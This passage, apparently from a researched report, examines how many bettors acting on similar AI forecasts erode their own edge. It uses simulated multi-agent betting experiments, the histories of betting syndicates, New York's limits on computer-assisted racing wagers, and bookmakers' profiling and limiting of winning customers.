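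Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 and told it that it could use the number in any way or ignore it. The correlation between the Pro agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in games with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in games with six, but hardly changed in games with three.

Pro's advantage did not return. It was −0.04 with two Pro agents and +0.03 with three, both too close to zero to matter. With six it was −0.24, a smaller loss than before, but that figure comes from a single run. The lone Pro agent's advantage fell from +0.11 to −0.04.

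One reason is that the agents mostly didn't use the number to choose randomly between A and B, for example by choosing A when it was below one half and B otherwise. Pro's choices matched that rule 58% of the time and Flash-Lite's 52%, compared with 50% by chance. Flash-Lite mentioned the number in 88% of its explanations, but its choices barely depended on it.

Randomising also reduces an agent's edge, because the agent ignores its forecast some of the time. A lone agent should not randomise, and agents in a crowd need to do it more as the crowd grows. In the example with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, when half the group uses the stronger model, each stronger agent has to replace its choice with a coin toss at least two-thirds of the time. Even then it earns at most 0.2 points per round, compared with 0.6 when the stronger model is rare. When 80% of the group uses the stronger model, each stronger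 agent has to toss a coin about 92% of the time and earns at most 0.05 points per round.

Randomising at a fixed rate therefore only delays the point at which the advantage becomes a loss. The agents could not choose a better rate because they weren't told how many copies of their own model were playing. The Flash-Lite agents also received the random numbers, which changed the crowd that Pro was trying to predict. Giving the numbers only to the Pro agents would have been a cleaner test.

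### Traders who cannot count each other

Professional investors have the same difficulty. In *Presidential Address*, a speech to the American Finance Association, Stein (2009) gave two reasons why markets might not become more efficient as professionals replace ordinary investors. One was that investors borrow to trade, which can lead to forced sales. The other was crowding, which can arise because for many strategies a trader cannot know how many others are entering the same trade.

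Stein called such strategies unanchored, meaning that the traders don't base their buying on their own estimate of what the asset is worth. Momentum, which means buying shares that have recently risen, is an example. When too many people follow it, the shares rise further, which gives them a reason to buy more. A trader who thinks a share is worth $60 has an anchor and stops buying when the price gets there, however many others are buying.

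A bettor who has estimated a horse's chance of winning has an anchor of this kind. If the true chance is 30%, decimal odds below 3.33 lose money on average, and on an exchange the bettor can refuse them. The anchor can fail in a parimutuel pool, where the bettor has to commit before seeing the final odds. It can also fail if an AI model treats falling odds as evidence that the horse has a better chance than it first estimated. The model's forecast then rises as the odds fall, and it can keep recommending the bet after the edge has gone. Many models' forecasts do stay close to the market price when they are given it.

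Knowing how many others have already made the same bet would help an individual bettor, but it might not help bettors as a group. *Learning in Crowded Markets* (Kondor and Zawadowski, 2015) models traders who discover the same opportunity one after another and can pay to learn how many got there first. Early traders gain the most. When there are few traders, they all enter without paying for this information.

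Once there are many traders, adding more does not change the total number who enter. Each one is more cautious and spends more to find out their place in the queue. That spending is mostly wasted, because it decides who gets the profit without making the market work better. Traders in this model know how many rivals could enter, so on average they overshoot by less than the ten bettors who thought they were alone.

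### How a bettor can spot a crowd

The clearest sign that many people are betting on the same forecast is that the odds repeatedly get worse right after a bettor bets. Large bets also move the odds by themselves. To rule that out, the bettor can skip some of the AI model's picks at random and record what happens to their odds. If the odds get worse just as fast on the skipped picks, other people's bets are probably moving them. Those people may have reached the same view without AI, but the effect on the edge is the same.

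Shrinking closing line value is a slower sign. Suppose a bettor used to take odds of 2.08 on outcomes that closed at 2.00, a closing line value of 4%, and now gets only 2.04, or 2%. The forecasts may be as good as before, but other people may be acting on them sooner. If closing line value typically varies by about 5 percentage points from bet to bet, 200 bets are enough to reveal a drop of that size, while seeing it in profits would take thousands. But closing line value also shrinks if the model gets worse or the bookmaker starts setting more accurate opening odds.

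Crowding can produce a high closing line value even on losing bets. Suppose the true chance is 50% and a tipster bets at 1.95, which loses money on average. If thousands of followers then push the odds down to 1.80, the tipster has a closing line value of 8.3% and an edge of −2.5%. The same can happen to the first people who act on a popular chatbot's pick. Checking whether the picks win as often as the closing odds imply would reveal the problem, but it takes many more bets than measuring closing line value.

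In a parimutuel pool, the warning comes too late for the current race, but it can help with later ones. A bettor can compare the odds when they bet to the final odds. In the example, the odds fall from 4.15 to 2.15. If most of the late money came from people with the same forecast, the bettor can calculate from this drop that about $30,300 arrived, ten times their own stake.

Acting on that is harder if everyone else learns the same lesson. If all ten bettors decide that the race was too crowded and skip the next one, its edge returns to 24.5% but nobody bets on it. If they all notice this, they all return for the race after that. Ten AI agents that review the same results with the same model could easily do this, much like Arthur's bar-goers with identical rules.

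A bettor can't always spot a crowd in time. When many bets arrive together in the last second, nobody can react, and a bettor with only a few dozen bets can't tell whether poor results came from a crowd or from bad luck. But a bettor can ask several public chatbots about the race before betting. If they all give the same forecast, many other people could have it too, though this doesn't show how many of them will bet.

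## Syndicates and computer betting in racing pools

A betting syndicate is a group that bets jointly from one set of forecasts and one pool of money. If the ten bettors who backed the same horse without allowing for each other had formed a syndicate, they would have placed one shared stake and expected a profit instead of a loss, as long as they agreed on the stake and kept the forecast to themselves.

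Syndicates have used computer models since about 1980, and have often found it harder to keep a forecast private than to make it. People who ask the same chatbot about a race also share a model, but they don't know each other and can't agree on how much to bet.

### Bill Benter in Hong Kong

Bill Benter and Alan Woods began betting on Hong Kong races with a computer model in the mid-1980s. They had lost $120,000 by the end of their first season, in the summer of 1986. Benter kept improving the model. In 1994 he published *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008, a reprint), which describes the method and five years of profitable betting with it.

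Benter started with a statistical model, fitted to past races, that estimated each horse's chance from facts such as its recent results. He then combined that estimate with the chance implied by the public odds:

combined chance = (model's chance)^α × (public's chance)^β, rescaled so that the chances of all the horses add up to 100%

The weights α and β also come from past races. Suppose the model gives the horse from the $100,000 pool a 42% chance, the public gives it 20%, and both weights are 0.5. If the model and the public agree on the relative chances of the other horses, the combined chance is about 30%. At odds of 4.15, a bettor who trusted the 42% would calculate an edge of 74%, whereas the combined figure gives 24.5%.

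The public odds help because other bettors have information that isn't in the model, such as how a horse looked before the race. Combining the odds with the model's estimates also limits the damage from the model's mistakes. Similar mistakes cost the AI models money in the simulated Premier League season.

The last step is to set the stake. Under Kelly's rule, corrected for the bet's effect on the odds, a syndicate with $1 million would stake about $2,900 on this horse, or 0.3% of its money. A rich syndicate therefore needs large pools more than a larger bankroll.

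Publishing the method didn't end the profits, probably because readers still had to collect the data and build their own model. Woods, by then a rival, ran a team on code that Benter had written, and some employees moved between the two teams. Woods still made $10 million in the 1994–95 season. Two teams with closely related models could both do well because Hong Kong's pools were very large and few other bettors had similar models.

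### The Computer Group and its followers

Michael Kent worked on nuclear submarines at Westinghouse before he wrote a program to predict college football results. He moved to Las Vegas in 1979 to bet on its forecasts. According to The Daily Beast's *The Godfathers of Sports Betting*, Kent disliked carrying bags of cash, so he offered Ivan Mindlin, an orthopaedic surgeon and heavy gambler, half the profits to place the bets and collect the winnings. The operation became known as the Computer Group.

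The Computer Group bet with bookmakers instead of into a pool, mostly on the point spread, the head start a bookmaker gives the weaker team. One set of ledgers showed $14 million in profit on $135 million of bets between 1980 and 1985, a return of about 10%, according to mustbemoose's *The Computer Group*. At the usual odds of 1.91, that return requires a win rate of about 58%, so the 60% to 65% that gamblers credited the group with in Sports Illustrated's *Using Your Computer For Fun And Profit* (1986) was probably a little high.

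The group's instructions rated each bet from zero to nine, and the rating changed with the spread, according to FBI affidavits quoted in Sports Illustrated. In one game, West Texas State was a seven with a head start of nine points, a six with 8½ and a four with eight. Whoever placed the bet could see how quickly the edge was shrinking. A tip that only names West Texas State doesn't show this, and neither does a chatbot's pick without a probability.

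The group hid its bets by using "beards", people with no visible connection to it, and by betting in many cities just before a game, which left bookmakers no time to react. Other gamblers still spotted and copied the bets, so the group began to mislead them. Before a game between Southern Methodist University and Texas A&M, it bet on Southern Methodist early in the week and pushed the spread from six points to eight. An hour before the game, it bet twice as much on Texas A&M with the eight-point head start, which was the bet it had wanted all along, and anyone who had copied the first bet was on the wrong side.

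The larger leak came from Mindlin, who secretly opened offices in New York and Las Vegas where dozens of employees used Kent's forecasts to make bets of their own. Kent believed the group consisted of family, Mindlin and a few helpers. Billy Walters, a professional gambler who joined in 1984, later guessed that 1,000 people might have been using the information. Their bets must have worsened some of the odds Kent got, though nobody measured by how much.

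The FBI wrongly suspected the group of illegal bookmaking and raided more than 40 locations in January 1985. The group broke up in 1987, and Kent kept betting with his brother and a friend.

### The computer teams in American racing

Modern racing syndicates place their bets by computer, which the industry calls computer-assisted wagering (CAW). California tracks apply the label to anyone who places more than five bets a second, and New York's main tracks set the threshold at six.

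Elite Turf Club, a company that handles bets for such teams, told California's racing regulator in *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (Elite Turf Club, 2024) that it had between 12 and 20 customers at any time and had added fewer than five in four years. Each must bet at least $20 million a year, and all of them employ people to build models or software. Two racetrack operators owned the company, 1/ST Racing with 80% and the New York Racing Association (NYRA) with 20%. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, owns a similar service. These operators therefore profit from the teams' bets both as racetracks and as owners of the betting services.

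This small group supplies a large share of the money. Elite says Santa Anita Park, a 1/ST track near Los Angeles, aims for the teams' bets to make up about 20% of its handle, the total amount bet. At NYRA's tracks, their share was 20% to 22% until early 2026.

### Why the teams bet last

Everyone in a pool gets the same final odds, so a syndicate that bets early gains nothing and only reveals its opinion to other bettors. Waiting also improves the forecast, because a method like Benter's uses the public odds, which are most informative when nearly all the money is in the pool.

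The teams therefore wait until just before the race starts, compare the odds with their own estimates and send thousands of bets within seconds, as Hegarty (2021) explains in *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs*. AmTote, which processes the bets, can accept up to 2,000 a second from one customer.

Elite says that its customers see the same odds as everyone else, at the same time. But the final odds take 13 to 17 seconds to calculate after the last bet, so they often appear when the horses are already running. A horse that showed odds of 3.50 when someone bet on it may pay only 2.60 if it wins.

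The teams can't see one another's last bets either, so they are in much the same position as the ten uncoordinated bettors. Elite acknowledges that late changes in the odds depend partly on whether several teams back the same horse. In a sample of Santa Anita's win pools, the teams placed about 17% of all the money and 43% of what arrived in the last minute. They lost every bet they made in several of those races. Similar models would produce that result, but so would different models that each missed the winner. Elite's letter gives no figure for how alike the teams' bets were.

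### How rebates work

A rebate is a part of each stake paid back to high-volume bettors, win or lose. Rebates to computer teams often amount to half the takeout, according to Rhodes College economists Gramm and McKinney in *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*. The rebate lets professional bettors push a horse's odds lower before the bet stops being profitable.

In the $100,000 pool with its 17% takeout, a rebate of r adds r to the edge on the horse with a 30% chance:

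edge = p(1 − t)/s − 1 + r

With a 10% rebate, the edge lasts until the horse's share of the pool reaches 0.249/0.90, or 27.7%, which takes about $10,600 in extra bets instead of $6,500. The odds are then 3.00, and a bettor without the rebate loses an average of 10 cents per dollar on that horse, even with a perfect forecast.

The table shows how far professional teams with a 10% rebate would go if they all had this forecast.

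| Who bets | Total added | Final odds | Edge with the rebate | Edge without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | $0 | 4.15 | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| One team | $4,740 | 3.51 | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| Ten teams, allowing for each other | $9,610 | 3.07 | 2.2% | −7.8% |
| Teams keep joining until no profit is left | $10,600 | 3.00 | 0% | −10.0% |

The single team expects to make about $730, including a $474 rebate. Because the rebate grows with the stake, the team bets over 50% more than it would without one. An ordinary bettor who bets on the same horse can still profit when only one team is in the pool, but not when there are ten.

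To profit in a pool like this, a chatbot user needs a better forecast than the teams have, since an equally good one loses money. AI tools may help one person build a model that used to need a staff, but getting the rebate still requires betting millions of dollars a year.

Older figures suggest that rebates made the difference between profit and loss for many professionals. *Computer bets hurt players* (Hegarty, 2004) describes a study by the consulting firm NERA for the racing industry. The study used data from six "rebate shops", which took bets from high-volume customers and returned part of each stake. In 2003, customers at the best-performing shop got back 98.6% of their stakes before rebates, and those at the worst got back 90.7%, compared with about 80% for ordinary bettors. Each shop's customers as a group therefore lost money before rebates that year, although one shop's customers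 had got back 106% in 2002.

### What the teams cost other bettors

The teams' winnings come from the other bettors, not from the track. In Elite's own example, the teams bet $20,000 of a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout and get back 90% of what they bet. The pool pays out $80,000, of which the teams collect $18,000. That leaves $62,000 for the other bettors, who bet $80,000. They get back 77.5%, as if the takeout were 22.5%.

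Elite argues that if the teams were excluded, the next most skilful bettors would win that money, not casual bettors. That is partly right, but bettors without a rebate have to stop betting sooner. In the pool example they stop after adding $6,500, and someone who backs the horse at the resulting odds breaks even on average instead of losing 10%.

The teams' stronger defence is that their betting makes the odds more accurate. The horse's true chance is 30%, but the public had put only 20% of the money on it. Professional money raises that share to 24.9% without a rebate and 27.7% with one, so the rebate makes the odds more accurate. People who backed the other horses benefit, as their average loss falls from about 27% to 20%. The main losers are those who also picked the underrated horse and expected to be paid at the earlier odds.

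The industry usually defends the teams by pointing to how much they bet. Elite says that about 4 cents of every dollar the teams bet at Santa Anita and Del Mar goes towards prize money, more than the tracks receive from many bets placed in Las Vegas casinos. But according to the NERA study, when Woodbine, a Toronto track, cut off two rebate shops in 2004, the amount bet fell by 5.1% while the track's revenue rose by 1.6%. The effective takeout for other bettors fell from 22% to 20.8%. This was one track in one year, so other changes could have contributed.

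Many critics accept that some bettors will forecast better than others. In Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026), Jon Stettin, a professional horseplayer, objects to an advantage that changes the odds after other customers have bet. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pari-mutuel wagering* (2026), a bill drafted in January, would have required tracks to offer everyone in a pool the same rebates, technology and speed.

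Seven horseplayers have filed a racketeering suit alleging that computer betting has turned American pools into an illegal gambling operation. The tracks and bet-processing companies have asked the court to dismiss it, according to *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit* (Tupikova, 2026).

### New York's first limits

NYRA runs the Aqueduct, Belmont Park and Saratoga racetracks. On 28 July 2021 it stopped computer teams from betting into its win pools shortly before each race. Hegarty reported a cutoff of three minutes before post time, the scheduled start, but NYRA later said it was two.

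The teams left the win pools because they could no longer estimate the final odds, as most other bets arrive after the cutoff. Over the next three weeks, the win pools were about 12% smaller per race. Total betting per race across all pools stayed at $2.01 million, but those weeks included some of the biggest race days of the summer, which may have hidden a drop.

NYRA had also barred the teams from a few other bets, including the Late Pick 5, in which bettors try to pick the winners of the day's last five races. The teams could still bet on the Early Pick 5, which covers the first five races and has the same 15% takeout and minimum stake. Gramm and McKinney estimated how much the teams were betting by measuring the share of each of the two pools that arrived in the last odds update before the start, over Aqueduct's winter seasons.

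| Pool | Late computer betting | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Pick 5 | Allowed | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| Late Pick 5 | Barred | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Win | Barred | 11.0% | 16.8% |
| Exacta (first two horses in order) | Allowed | 17.5% | 44.3% |
| Trifecta (first three in order) | Allowed | 20.9% | 47.6% |

The gap between the two Pick 5 pools grew from about 6 percentage points to a peak of 23 in 2024, then fell to 19. Gramm and McKinney conclude that the teams supply about a fifth of the Early Pick 5. Late money also grew in the pools closed to the teams, presumably because ordinary bettors were using their phones and betting later. The raw figures for the exacta and trifecta therefore overstate the teams' share.

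Gramm and McKinney say no other track had such a sharp rise in late money in these more complicated bets. Teams shut out of New York's win pools may have moved their money to the pools still open to them. But the data begin after the 2021 cutoff, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Gramm also bets on races, so he competes with the teams.

### The 2026 speed limit

NYRA extended the cutoff to its remaining pools in 2026. The official announcement of 30 January, McKenna's *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (2026), required computer betting in those pools to stop one minute before post time and kept the earlier win-pool rule. It set a start date of 5 February, but trade reports of a NYRA briefing in May say the change took effect on 11 February.

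The rule limits speed but doesn't ban anyone. NYRA counts betting as computer-assisted only above six bets a second, so a team can still place up to 360 bets in the last minute. A race with ten horses has 90 possible exactas, which take 15 seconds to cover at that rate. A superfecta, which names the first four horses in order, has 5,040 combinations and would take 14 minutes. The limit therefore matters most for the complicated bets that the teams like best.

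NYRA measured the effect with a volatility index, the average change in odds across all the horses in a race. In exacta pools, the index fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 after the rule began, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). About 20 teams had been betting at NYRA's tracks. The departure of two teams accounts for most of the lost money. The others now send most of their bets just before the cutoff.

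Because those bets arrive earlier, other people have time to see the odds move and respond. A bettor could copy the teams' bets, as gamblers once copied the Computer Group's.

The index fell sharply, but the comparison covers only one winter month and the three and a half months after it, with no figures for other tracks over the same period. The index also measures how much the odds move, not how accurate the final odds are. If the teams that left were correcting mistakes in the odds, New York's odds could now be steadier but less accurate.

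The table compares the amounts bet in 2026 with the same periods of 2025. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published totals.

| Period in 2026 | Computer teams | Everyone else | Total | Teams' share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February–28 May | −48.4% | −2.6% | about −12% | 20–22%, 12–13% |
| Belmont Stakes festival, June | −44.7% | about +13% | about +1% | 20.2%, 11% |
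| Saratoga, July–September | −24.2% | +10.2% | +3.5% | about 20%, 14% |

Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*, the source of the spring figures, gives the fall in NYRA's total as 3.4%. The other two percentages together imply a fall of about 12%, so the three figures cannot all be right. Across American racing, betting fell by 3.4% over the same months. Ordinary betting in New York therefore did slightly better than the market, which is weak evidence that steadier odds attracted bettors.

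Winter weather makes the early results harder to interpret. NYRA cancelled nine days of racing and moved many of them from weekends to weekdays. The total bet in the first quarter fell by 23.9%, and the decline in computer betting accounted for only about five percentage points of that. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, said that the rule had cost revenue but called the lost betting "destructive of the customer experience".

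The summer looked much better. The teams bet $22.1 million at the five-day Belmont Stakes festival, down from $40.0 million, but ordinary bettors more than made up the difference, according to TDN's *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026). Saratoga then took a record $905.4 million in bets, according to Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026). The teams bet $41.3 million less there than in the previous summer, while everybody else bet about $72 million more.

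O'Rourke credits some of this growth to greater confidence in the odds. In TrueNicks' *NYRA CEO Pleased With Numbers for 'Longest' Spa Meet* (2026), he also argues that ordinary bettors are worth more in the long run because they keep betting their winnings.

Better racing conditions could explain much of the rise. Saratoga held 464 races in both summers, but rain forced only 17 from grass to dirt in 2026, compared with 33 in 2025, and 206 were run on grass, up from 176. Grass races averaged 8.66 horses, 1.33 more than dirt races, and larger fields usually attract more betting. The rise also looks larger because betting was weak in 2025, when it fell short of the 2024 level on 14 of the last 17 days, according to Daily Racing Form (2025).

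Betting on Whitney Day, one of Saratoga's biggest days, fell from a record $49.7 million in 2025 to $46.9 million in 2026, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Reports Second-Largest Handle for a Whitney Day*.

The split between teams and ordinary bettors is uncertain too. Stettin asks whether NYRA counts a known team as ordinary once it slows to six bets a second. Some teams might also bet through other people's accounts, as the Computer Group did. If the entire $41.3 million drop in recorded team betting had come from team bets being counted as ordinary, ordinary betting at Saratoga would still have risen, but by about 4% instead of 10%.

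The smaller computer share should save other bettors about a cent per dollar bet. If the takeout is 20% and the teams get back 90% of what they bet, as Elite assumes, a 21% computer share raises everyone else's effective takeout by 2.7 percentage points, and a 12.5% share raises it by 1.4. The gain could be larger if the two teams that left were among the most successful, or smaller if the remaining teams now win more.

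## How bookmakers detect and limit winning customers

New York's racetracks slowed the computer teams down, but bookmakers have more reason to act against customers with an edge, because they pay the winners themselves. They can also limit individual accounts. For someone betting on an AI model's forecasts, a limit can end the profit even if the edge remains.

### How a bookmaker profiles an account

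Bookmakers, like bettors, use closing line value because it reveals skill much sooner than profit does. If a customer's odds beat the closing line by 2% on average, and that margin varies by about 5 percentage points from bet to bet, 100 bets show the margin as clearly as about 40,000 bets would show a 2% profit.

Bookmakers can limit customers because of the markets they choose, even before they have built up a betting record. Jack Andrews, a professional bettor, told Massachusetts regulators that DraftKings limited him about three weeks after mobile betting became legal in New Jersey, when he was down $600. According to New England Public Media (2024), the company's traders later explained that he had been betting on the second innings of baseball games, which they took as a sign that he was knowledgeable.

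Bookmakers also look at the timing of bets. Odds offered during a game lag behind events by a few seconds, and a customer who bets in that gap can profit without forecasting anything. Edelstein (2026) reported in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* that DraftKings told one customer it had limited the account for apparently trying to exploit such delays.

A bookmaker that limits customers early will limit many who have no skill. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 customers beat the closing line by 2% on average and the rest only match it. If the bookmaker limits everyone who has beaten the line by an average of at least 2% after 25 bets, it catches about 500 of the skilled customers and about 2,250 of the others. If it waits for 100 bets, it catches the same number of skilled customers and almost nobody else, but it has to pay the winners in the meantime.

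### From a profile to a limit

A stake factor is the share of the normal maximum bet that a bookmaker allows a customer. If the normal maximum is $2,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet $100. Some customers have a factor above 1 and can bet more than the normal maximum. A factor of zero blocks every bet. Bookmakers can also limit a customer in certain markets only, or close the account.

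A small limit can be more useful to a bookmaker than a ban, because a skilled customer's bets help it correct its odds. Suppose an outcome has a 50% chance and the bookmaker mistakenly offers 2.10. A customer it knows to be skilled bets $1,000, which costs the bookmaker $50 on average. If it then cuts the odds to 1.95 before other customers stake $20,000 on the same outcome, it earns an average of $500 from those bets instead of losing $1,000.

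A retail bookmaker can get much of the same information free by copying the odds of a company that accepts known winners, such as SBOBet. It then has less reason to tolerate its own winning customers.

### How many customers bookmakers limit

The most direct evidence on who gets limited comes from Massachusetts, where the gambling regulator asked every licensed bookmaker for the stake factor and closing line value of each customer whose limit differed from the default. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that 0.64% of accounts had reduced limits on 10 December 2024. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have reduced limits, and customers who didn't were more likely to have raised limits. The commission did not publish how strong this relationship was.

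It then asked for the same customers' figures as of 1 June 2025. Most stake factors hadn't changed, even where closing line value had changed substantially. Limits seem to last, so someone who follows a good AI tool for a few months may still have a low limit long after the tool loses its edge.

In Britain, the Gambling Commission collected 2024 data on almost 15 million active accounts. It counted only restrictions that companies imposed for commercial reasons, leaving out checks for money laundering or problem gambling. SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* reports that 643,779 accounts, or 4.31%, had at least one such restriction. Bookmakers had reduced the stake factor on 2.68% of all active accounts and closed 2.23%, and many customers had both happen to them. The 2.68% is the closest match to the Massachusetts figure and about four times as high.

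The table shows how severe the reduced limits were. The published British shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so the last figure is given as a range.

| Customer's limit, as a share of the normal maximum | Massachusetts | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 12.7% | 22.4% |
| 1% to 49% | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| 50% or more | 17.7% | 12–14% |

In Massachusetts, 57.6% of the limited accounts, the largest group, could bet between 1% and 24% of the default maximum. In Britain, about 59% could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

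British bookmakers restricted winners more often, but they also restricted many losers. According to the law firm Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. These figures imply that about 8% of accounts in profit were restricted, against about 3% of the rest. Over 90% of winners could still bet normally, presumably because most of them had been lucky and bookmakers expected to win the money back.

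Part of the gap may come from timing, because an account that closes while in profit stays in profit, whereas an unrestricted customer keeps betting and will probably lose in the end.

Surveys of keen bettors give much higher figures. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* describes a poll of almost 10,000 people in which 31.9% had faced a restriction on at least one account in the past year, up from 25.6% in the paper's 2023 survey. One person can hold accounts with many bookmakers, and people who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more seriously than most. The regulators' figures are better for estimating how often bookmakers limit accounts, but the survey may be closer to what a serious bettor should expect.

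### A profitable strategy that the limits ended

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tried to make money betting on football. They used the average odds across up to 32 bookmakers as the forecast instead of making their own, and looked for a single bookmaker whose odds were far more generous.

They first checked the average odds against the results of 479,440 matches. Dividing one by the average odds gave a consensus probability that followed the real frequency of results almost exactly, once they subtracted a few percentage points for the bookmakers' margin. The amount was 3.4 points for home wins, 3.7 for away wins and 5.7 for draws. They then placed a bet whenever:

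best available odds > 1 / (consensus probability − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the consensus probability is 50% and the rule is to bet at any odds above 2.22. The true chance of a home win is about 46.6%, so a bet at 2.22 has an edge of about 3.5%.

They tested the rule twice on past odds, then on live odds without staking money, and finally with real bets of $50.

| Test | Period | Bets | Return per dollar staked |
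|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, at closing odds | January 2005–June 2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulated, at odds 1 to 5 hours before the match | September 2015–February 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, no money staked | March–April 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real money | April–September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

The real-money bets made a profit of $957.50. That is a 7.2% return on 265 bets of $50, so the published 8.5% is either a mistake or reflects smaller stakes on some bets. Either way, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the profit could easily have been luck. Even with the earlier live test included, Kaunitz and colleagues estimated a 1 in 11 chance that random betting would have done as well.

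Most of the evidence for an edge therefore comes from the simulations, which assume that a bettor could get the recorded odds. In the live test, about 30% of the odds on the researchers' screen had already changed at the bookmaker. The researchers reran the simulation without a random 30% of matches, and the strategy still made money. But the most generous odds probably disappear first, so the real return may be lower than in that simulation.

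Within months of Kaunitz and colleagues placing their first real bets, several bookmakers began to refuse their bets or accept only part of the stake. Sportingbet allowed $1.25 on one bet and Betway $10.45 on another. The group stopped betting, partly because the bookmakers probably didn't choose at random which bets to cut. If a bookmaker refuses the best bets, the ones it accepts may have no edge left.

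The bookmakers had lost less than $1,000 in total, so the pattern of the bets probably worried them more than the losses. Someone who bets only when one bookmaker's odds are out of line with the others' will usually beat the closing line. The researchers also published their code. People who run it on the same odds will get the same list of bets at the same time, even if they don't share a forecasting model.

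### Why similar customers alarm a bookmaker

A bookmaker with many small customers normally relies on them to disagree. Suppose 10,000 people each stake $50 on an even game, at odds of 1.91 on either team. If they choose sides independently, the amounts bet on the two teams typically differ by $50 × √10,000, or $5,000, which is 1% of the total staked.

If their choices are correlated, the gap is much larger, for the same reason that a crowd of similar forecasters is worth so few independent ones. With N customers and a correlation of ρ between each pair of choices:

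typical imbalance = $50 × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.25 gives an imbalance of about $250,000, and if everyone agrees, it is the full $500,000. The table shows what the bookmaker makes or loses if it doesn't change its odds. The last column assumes that the more popular team really has a 55% chance of winning.

| Correlation between choices | Typical imbalance | Popular team wins | Popular team loses | Average if the popular team has a 55% chance |
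|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | +$17,725 | +$27,275 | +$22,000 |
| 0.25 | $250,000 | −$216,250 | +$261,250 | −$1,400 |
| 1 | $500,000 | −$455,000 | +$500,000 | −$25,300 |

If the game really is even, the bookmaker makes $22,500 on average in all three cases, and the correlation only makes its results less predictable. A bookmaker can absorb that variation over a long season, and the one in Levitt's data even profited from lopsided betting. Correlated bets are dangerous to the bookmaker when the bettors' shared view is right.

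A limit on bet size offers a bookmaker little protection when many customers use similar AI models and place the same bet. A bookmaker would refuse a $500,000 bet from one unknown customer, but 10,000 customers betting $50 each stake the same total while staying well under the limit. The bookmaker can cut everyone's limit, change the odds or try to identify the group.

Changing the odds limits a bookmaker's losses if the bets arrive slowly. If the bookmaker cuts the odds on the 55% team from 1.91 to 1.80 after the first 1,000 bets, it expects to lose about $2,500 on those bets and make a small profit on the rest. If thousands of AI agents check the odds on the same schedule and bet within a few seconds of each other, the bookmaker may have no time to react.

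If all the customers have the same forecast, the bookmaker learns nearly everything from the first few accounts and little from the thousands that follow. It may make sense to keep accepting one skilled customer's bets for the information in them, but there is little reason to lose money to 10,000 customers for the same information.

### Whether AI users look like a syndicate

Bookmakers look for customers who act together. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Packet 5.21.24 OPEN* (2024) includes the house rules that Fanatics gave the state. These rules apply a daily payout limit to each person, with a separate provision for customers Fanatics believes have acted as a group to get around the limit.

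In June 2026, Fanatics told several limited customers that their behaviour matched "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions", according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. Arbitrage means betting on every outcome across bookmakers whose odds differ enough to guarantee a profit. Another notice that month, quoted in Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*, cited "coordinated or structured wagering activity".

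Neither notice mentions AI. There seems to be no public case of a bookmaker limiting people because they used the same AI tool or let an automated agent place their bets. The possibility is an inference from how these systems appear to work.

A bookmaker's records show which account placed a bet, on what, at what odds and when. If fifty accounts back the same little-known tennis player within a minute, the records look much the same whether the accounts belong to one syndicate, to subscribers of one tipster or to people who separately asked the same chatbot. The Computer Group, a betting syndicate, placed bets through people with no visible connection to it, so a bookmaker has good reason not to assume that fifty names are fifty independent customers. It could limit a new customer who has never won, because they happen to bet like accounts it has already restricted.

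The risk is probably small on popular matches. The four AI assistants that forecast the World Cup usually chose the favourite, as do thousands of people who have never used a chatbot. Similar bets stand out more in markets that few customers bet on, such as the second innings in Andrews' case. Original research is also most likely to find an edge in those markets.

AI users could lose money and still look like winners, since the first people to bet on a popular AI pick can have a high closing line value on losing bets. A bookmaker that judged them on closing line value alone would turn away customers it profits from.

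It is also unclear whether bookmakers use AI to make these decisions. Massachusetts asked them in April 2025 but promised to keep their answers confidential. In September 2026, the state's commission told its staff to question DraftKings about a New York Times investigation and to survey other operators (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*).

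### The Massachusetts notification rule

The rule came out of a review that bookmakers were slow to join. Six of the state's seven operators declined to attend the commission's first public discussion of limits in May 2024. A month later, all of them agreed to attend another, according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Sports-Betting Operators Agree To Discuss Player Wagering Limits* (2024).

In December 2025 the Massachusetts commission considered a rule that would only have required bookmakers to tell customers they had been limited. The rule it adopted in February 2026, which took effect on 1 June, also requires "a specific explanation" and a list of the markets affected. Massachusetts was the first American state to regulate the limiting of customers.

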